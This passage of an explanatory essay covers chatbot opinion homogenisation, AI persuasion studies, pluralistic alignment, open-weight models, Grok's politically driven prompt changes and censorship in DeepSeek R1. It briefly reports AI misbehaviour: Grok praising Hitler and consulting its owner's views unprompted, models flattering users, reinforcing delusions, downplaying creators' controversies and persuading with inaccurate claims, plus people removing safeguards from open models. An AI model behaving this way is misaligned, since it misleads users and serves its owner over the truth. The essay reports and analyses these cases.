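*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared human book reviews with reviews of the same books by five models. The human reviews were posted on Goodreads in 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them. Some models covered nearly the whole range of points that human reviewers raised, but rarer perspectives appeared less often in the models' reviews than in the human ones. All five models were small or are now dated, so the gap may be narrower today.

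*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces this uniformity to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so providers probably did not choose it. The researchers trained a small Llama model on nearly 1,000 examples of good answers, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model did not use the sandwich, and it compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It started using the sandwich only after the researchers had repeated that example five to seven times. They conclude that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, mostly reveals and strengthens preferences the model already has.

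Providers can still encourage variety through instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, including one that told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good. A provider could add a similar instruction to its system prompt so that users would not have to ask for variety.

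The Hivemind research provides good evidence that models tend to give the most common idea when many would do. It does not establish that they are more uniform than people. Uniform metaphors also don't necessarily mean uniform political answers, since a model that nearly always compares time to a river may still explain both sides of a tax debate. Models from different companies can also give sharply different answers about politics, as GPT and Grok did when Convovo made them choose candidates.

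### Whether users come to think alike

Chatbots' similar answers matter only if people absorb them, and the clearest signs of that so far are in how people write. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found style became less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing as language models spread. But people who write alike can still disagree, so experiments that measure attitudes are more informative about their views.

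*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

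*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards its position. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, which suggests that writing with the assistant influences people beyond the effect of the arguments themselves.

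The second experiment gave each of 1,097 people one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The assistant, now GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individuals change their minds. They warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

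Half a point is about an eighth of the scale's range, a large change for one short essay. However, the researchers had built in the bias deliberately, and an ordinary assistant with a milder slant would presumably move people less. They also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so the effect may not last. In the experiments, people moved towards one assistant's position, which would make a whole population's views more alike only if most people's assistants leaned the same way. Personalised slant, which the Princeton team looked for in ChatGPT's memory, would instead make users' views less alike.

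Conversations can influence people more than writing suggestions do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI raised agreement by about 13 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by about 21p per participant and canvassers by about 7p.

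AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Users are therefore a weak check on a chatbot's accuracy, so more of the responsibility falls on its provider.

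Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives further reasons for caution in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot in such experiments, but outside the laboratory a persuader first has to win someone's attention, which Simon considers harder than persuading them. Changing a view that someone already holds is harder still. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a stranger's political message that much time unpaid.

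Getting people's attention is harder for a political campaign than for a chatbot provider. A campaign has to interrupt people, whereas a provider's users arrive with questions and come back the next day. Small effects might build up over hundreds of conversations or fade between them, and these experiments did not test which. Most ordinary conversations are also not attempts to persuade anyone.

Even very persuasive AI would not necessarily make people's views more alike, because rival campaigns could use the same model to push voters in opposite directions. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a provider could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

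### Whether more agreement would be harmful

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks some convergence would be welcome. In the March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, Williams contrasts chatbots with social media, which took power from experts and established gatekeepers. Williams's central claim, as quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), is that language models are a "technocratising force" and "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

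According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams argues that social media helped populists less through fake news than by exposing voters to views outside the elite and making it easier to organise around them. Some of those views were conspiracy theories and quack science. Chatbots tend to give answers closer to the evidence and to what experts think. If people rely on them more, public debate could recover some of the common ground that social media eroded.

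There is still little direct evidence that chatbots make people's views more alike. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes an article that supports a similar view with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. It also links to an article on "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to reinforce a user's delusions. Those users move away from expert opinion, which counts against Williams's argument. Sycophancy also counts against it, since a model that changes its answer to suit a conservative or a progressive does not bring the two closer together.

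The case for chatbots giving everyone the same answer is strongest where experts have good evidence. If hundreds of millions of people learn that vaccines do not cause autism, the loss of variety in their views matters little. The death penalty is different because experts can say whether it deters murder but not whether it is just, so there is no expert consensus on the main question.

Experts can also be wrong. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until two Australian researchers showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. A chatbot that repeated the consensus of 1980 would have misinformed almost everyone who asked. As in the worked example, but on a much larger scale, people who all consult the same source make the same mistakes and are less likely to hear from the dissenters who could correct them.

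Sourati and colleagues argue that a society also needs people who reason in different ways, because varied groups are better at solving problems and adapting. They fear a loop in which people adopt the models' common phrases and ideas and then pass them on to others. This is plausible, but the harm to society is still a prediction. The experiments on writing and persuasion measured individual attitudes, not whether groups that rely on chatbots make worse decisions.

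### Models that represent several views

Pluralistic alignment aims to keep the benefits of accurate answers without losing reasonable disagreement. It means building models that represent several reasonable views instead of settling on one. Majer and colleagues use three versions of the idea, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024:

- An Overton model sets out the range of reasonable answers. Asked about the death penalty, it would explain the main positions for and against. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
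- A distributional model gives different answers on different occasions, in the proportions in which a population holds them. If 60% of people support the death penalty, about 60% of its answers would too.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user chooses, such as that of a Catholic or a libertarian.

An Overton model helps free inquiry most, because it shows the reader opposing views in a single answer. A distributional model may show each user only one view, even though users as a whole see many. A steerable model helps people who ask for the other side, but many will ask only for their own. In Majer and colleagues' book reviews, some models came close to the Overton standard but missed the distributional one because they underrepresented rarer perspectives.

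Pluralism suits questions of value better than settled questions of fact. A model that endorsed the vaccine myth in proportion to the number of people who believe it would mislead users. Someone must therefore decide which views are reasonable, normally the provider. In 1980, a good answer about ulcers would have given the consensus, the strength of the evidence and any serious rival explanation. A provider that defined reasonable views too narrowly would have left out the rival, and few users would have known. Open-weight models, which others can download and retrain, could let people outside the company define reasonable views differently.

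## Would competition and open-weight models keep chatbots diverse?

If no single provider should define reasonable disagreement for everyone, users might do better with many chatbots built by different groups. Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of this idea. Formerly chief AI scientist at Meta's research lab, LeCun is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, according to a biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). LeCun set out the argument in a speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, which Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, transcribes. It has four steps:

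1. AI assistants will soon carry nearly all the information people receive. Many people already ask an assistant instead of going to a library or a primary source.
2. No assistant is unbiased, so a handful of American and Chinese companies would pass their biases on to everyone.
3. People therefore need a wide variety of assistants, for the same reason that they need a varied press.
4. Most countries lack the money or skills to build a good language model alone. Variety therefore depends on open models that any government, company or university can adapt.

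The first step is a forecast, and few people depend on chatbots for news yet. The comparison with the press is also imperfect, because a chatbot's slant is harder to see than a newspaper's.

Meta once did much to make the fourth step possible. After weekly arguments among its leaders, Mark Zuckerberg decided to release Llama 2 openly, and many start-ups built on it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which reports LeCun's account of that decision, adds that Meta has since "clammed up" and that Chinese companies now lead open development. People can keep using the old Llama models, but they will get better open models only if a company chooses to release them.

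Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, reaches a similar conclusion because he fears censorship. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he accepts that every country bans some content, such as incitement to violence, but argues that once a platform has a system for restricting such material, governments and activists demand ever wider restrictions. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks the fight over restricting its output will matter more than the fight over restricting social media. He wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

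Open models could satisfy Andreessen and still disappoint LeCun, if nobody censored them but they all gave similar answers.

### What Grok shows about competition

Grok is a good test of whether competition alone brings variety, because Elon Musk promotes it as an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke". Bot Mutiny reports that when Convovo forced Grok and GPT to choose candidates, the two agreed in fewer than 10% of races. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), GPT more often searched the web for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. Someone who consulted both would therefore see a wider range of issues.

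But xAI has repeatedly changed Grok in ways that suited its owner, Elon Musk. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked search results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee for changing the instructions without approval. xAI reversed the change, but by April Grok had stopped naming the two men as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and called the question inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

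In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. It promised to monitor Grok constantly, tighten control over who could edit the system prompt, and publish the prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Even if both explanations are true, they are not very reassuring, because a single employee could change what Grok told everyone, and both times users of X noticed first.

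xAI cannot blame a rogue employee for what happened that summer. After Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6 xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially about government and the economy. They still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

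The changes were also hard to control. In early July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. Users then found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, without being instructed to. Programmer Simon Willison thought the model was probably using Musk's views as a guide to its own because he owned xAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI responded by instructing Grok to give its own reasoned view when asked for its preferences. Willison (2025) could quote the new wording because xAI now published its prompts.

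Published prompts do not reveal changes made in training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers about abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's answers in the same conversations that July. The newer version's positions differed markedly, and it answered conservatives more readily. The shift fits Musk's public statements, but an outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the comparison, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

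Other providers may have similar conflicts of interest. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. Grok's history is unusually well documented, partly because it answers in public on X.

Competition has therefore given users a chatbot with different answers, but one company decides how those answers differ and can change them within days. Counting brands can also overstate how much chatbots vary. In October 2026 Musk said that Grok Bot, xAI's personal assistant, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for some work (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*), so someone who chose Grok Bot to avoid Anthropic's judgments could still receive them.

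### How good the open-weight models are

A downloaded model stays the same whatever its maker later decides, and researchers can test the same version years later. But LeCun concedes that people "will just use the best system that's around", so open-weight models have to be nearly as good as closed ones to attract users.

By December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Benchmarks do not measure fairness on contested subjects, but a three-month lag would hardly matter to someone asking about the causes of a war or the arguments over a tax.

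Cost is a bigger obstacle. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to use one through a company that hosts it. That company can add its own system prompt and filters, which makes it another gatekeeper, but users can switch hosts and keep the same model.

### What retraining can change

Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it on new examples. Each example adjusts the weights slightly, making similar answers more likely. This costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it can change how a model handles politics. Phan and colleagues, for example, used it to make a small Qwen model more even-handed.

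A retrained model keeps most of what the original learned, including habits that its new owners may not notice. This matters most for Chinese models, which are the best open-weight ones. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The measures do not govern a model running on a computer in Paris, but if a company trained that model to comply with them, the effects of that training remain in its weights.

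DeepSeek's app can remove an answer after the model has written it, and the model itself has learned to refuse some questions or repeat official Chinese positions. Downloading the model removes only the app's censorship. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues studied DeepSeek's R1 model outside the company's app and collected a large set of politically sensitive prompts that R1 censored but other models did not. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, found that R1 refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Promptfoo wrote those prompts to provoke refusals, so the rate for ordinary questions would be far lower.

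The search company Perplexity tried to remove this censorship. It had experts identify about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 on roughly 40,000 prompts about them, and released the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller model from the same series in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The full-precision version resisted censorship, but refusals in line with the Chinese government's position returned in a compressed version, which stores each parameter less precisely to fit on cheaper hardware. The retraining had apparently suppressed some of the old behaviour without removing it.

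Volunteers also publish "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. These versions refuse far fewer requests, so they help people whose lawful questions the original would have turned away, but they also help with some dangerous requests. A model that stops refusing does not necessarily become more truthful. It may answer a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square with the Chinese government's account.

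### Whether people use the alternatives

Few people seem to look beyond the leading chatbots, though no reliable count exists of those who deliberately choose an open-weight model.

Many more people use an open-weight model without choosing it. A report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their customers get a different model from ChatGPT's, but the business picks it for them.

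Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, offers many thousands of retrained variants. Their number is a poor measure of diversity of opinion, since many only add a language, shrink a model or specialise it in a task such as coding. Most also descend from a few original families. Jiang and colleagues found similar answers across both open and closed models, though in response to creative requests rather than political ones. A better measure would be how much answers to the same contested questions differ among the variants people actually use.

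Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has bought the site itself, according to *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026). A company that controls where people find open models could influence which ones they try, even if it never changes the models' answers.

Different software could make switching easier. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, stores personal data on the user's device. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* explains that users can therefore change the underlying model without starting again. Nvidia's version starts with Nvidia's models but lets people choose others. This freedom brings risks, and Claw Times mentions 341 malicious add-ons designed to steal users' data. Most people keep default settings, so the ability to switch will probably matter more to enthusiasts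 than to the public.

### National models and Project Tapestry

Governments and universities can build alternatives that no company would find profitable. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to release the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can check what it learned from.

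India has funded BharatGen, a family of models for Indian languages and culture. Its text model Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters, and over a third of its training data is Indian content, according to India's Department of Science and Technology. Param-1 is much smaller than the leading open-weight models. LeCun calls the models that individual countries produce "good", but "not great". People who have ChatGPT on their phones may not switch to a national model out of patriotism.

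National models also give power to whoever funds them. A state that pays for a chatbot can press its developers to favour the government, and China already dictates values to private companies. A national model adds to free inquiry if citizens can use it alongside others, but would reduce free inquiry if the state made it the only chatbot available.

LeCun's answer to the problem of quality is Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research groups, runs the project with LeCun as chief science adviser. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own data, which never leaves its computers, and sends the updated parameters to a central system. The system merges the updates from all the partners and returns an improved model, which each partner can adapt to its own language and values. LeCun thinks releasing weights is not enough, because most of the world "downloads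 the result" while "almost no one shapes the process".

The first results, from September 2026, are modest. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together without moving any training data. Halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had faster equipment and finished early, taking in only a couple of updates from its Australian partner, so the partners learned less from each other than they had hoped.

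Further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A country could adapt the shared model, get the survey scores it wanted, and still give its citizens much the same chatbot as before. The AI Alliance has made this gap between survey answers and behaviour a priority for its next round of work. It plans to build a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a leading one from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

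If dozens of countries built on one shared model, they might all inherit its mistakes, as employers do when they adopt the same hiring algorithm.

### Defaults and bundling

Even a good alternative chatbot has to reach people, and a few companies control the phones, browsers and messaging apps where they would find it. This is the main argument of *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, summarises the argument and lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that those companies can connect to their assistants. An assistant that already has someone's email, calendar and documents is more useful than a newcomer and harder to leave. Colville fears that a dominant firm could then choose its users' news, favour advertisers, and even use access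 to essential services as a political weapon.

This warning concerns a market that only opened to the general public in mid-2026. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, stresses the rapid release of new models and intense rivalry between established companies and newcomers. ChatGPT's market lead supports that view, since OpenAI owns neither a major phone operating system nor a leading search engine. But Google has gained much of the share that ChatGPT has lost.

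Chatbots also need a search engine to answer questions about recent events. Google refused OpenAI's request for access to its search results, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, which draws on the American government's case against Google. A federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. In 2025 the court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. But the court let Google keep paying for default placement, and rejected a proposal to stop it from using its search monopoly to favour its own AI.

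European law goes further on paper. Under the Digital Markets Act, the owner of a dominant operating system must let users uninstall an AI agent that is not essential, and must give rival agents the same access to the device as its own. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* explains that the owner must also show a screen offering a choice of agents, but only if regulators have designated its own agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. The Act does not cover the underlying language models as such.

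After Meta blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own, the Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures, according to Claw Times. A company that never lets rivals onto its platform may escape such scrutiny.

Competition authorities can give people more chatbots to choose from, but they do not judge whether the chatbots offer different views. A choice screen with five assistants would do little for free inquiry if all five gave the same account of a disputed subject. The screen would still help users leave a provider that had started refusing lawful questions.

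### The security objection

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back. A provider that discovers criminals using its closed model can block their accounts or add safeguards, but people who have the weights can remove safeguards and run the model in private. Critics of open release worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

LeCun thinks these dangers are greatly overstated, and compares limits on open models to attempts to control the printing press in the 15th century. He argues that building a biological weapon is far harder than finding a recipe, and that software that detects security flaws also helps defenders fix them. The comparison with printing is less convincing for models that can carry out an attack themselves, which no book can do. Defenders also need time to fix a flaw after it is found. These are reasons to test powerful models before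 release, but they don't justify restricting every open model, since most are much weaker.

American politicians have a narrower concern about Chinese models. In their November 2026 report, the two House chairs call American companies' growing reliance on them a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. The Record reports that the chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. Individuals could still download Kimi or DeepSeek under this proposal. Companies that wanted government contracts would have to use closed models or American open ones for that work, and the American open models currently trail the Chinese ones by about three months.
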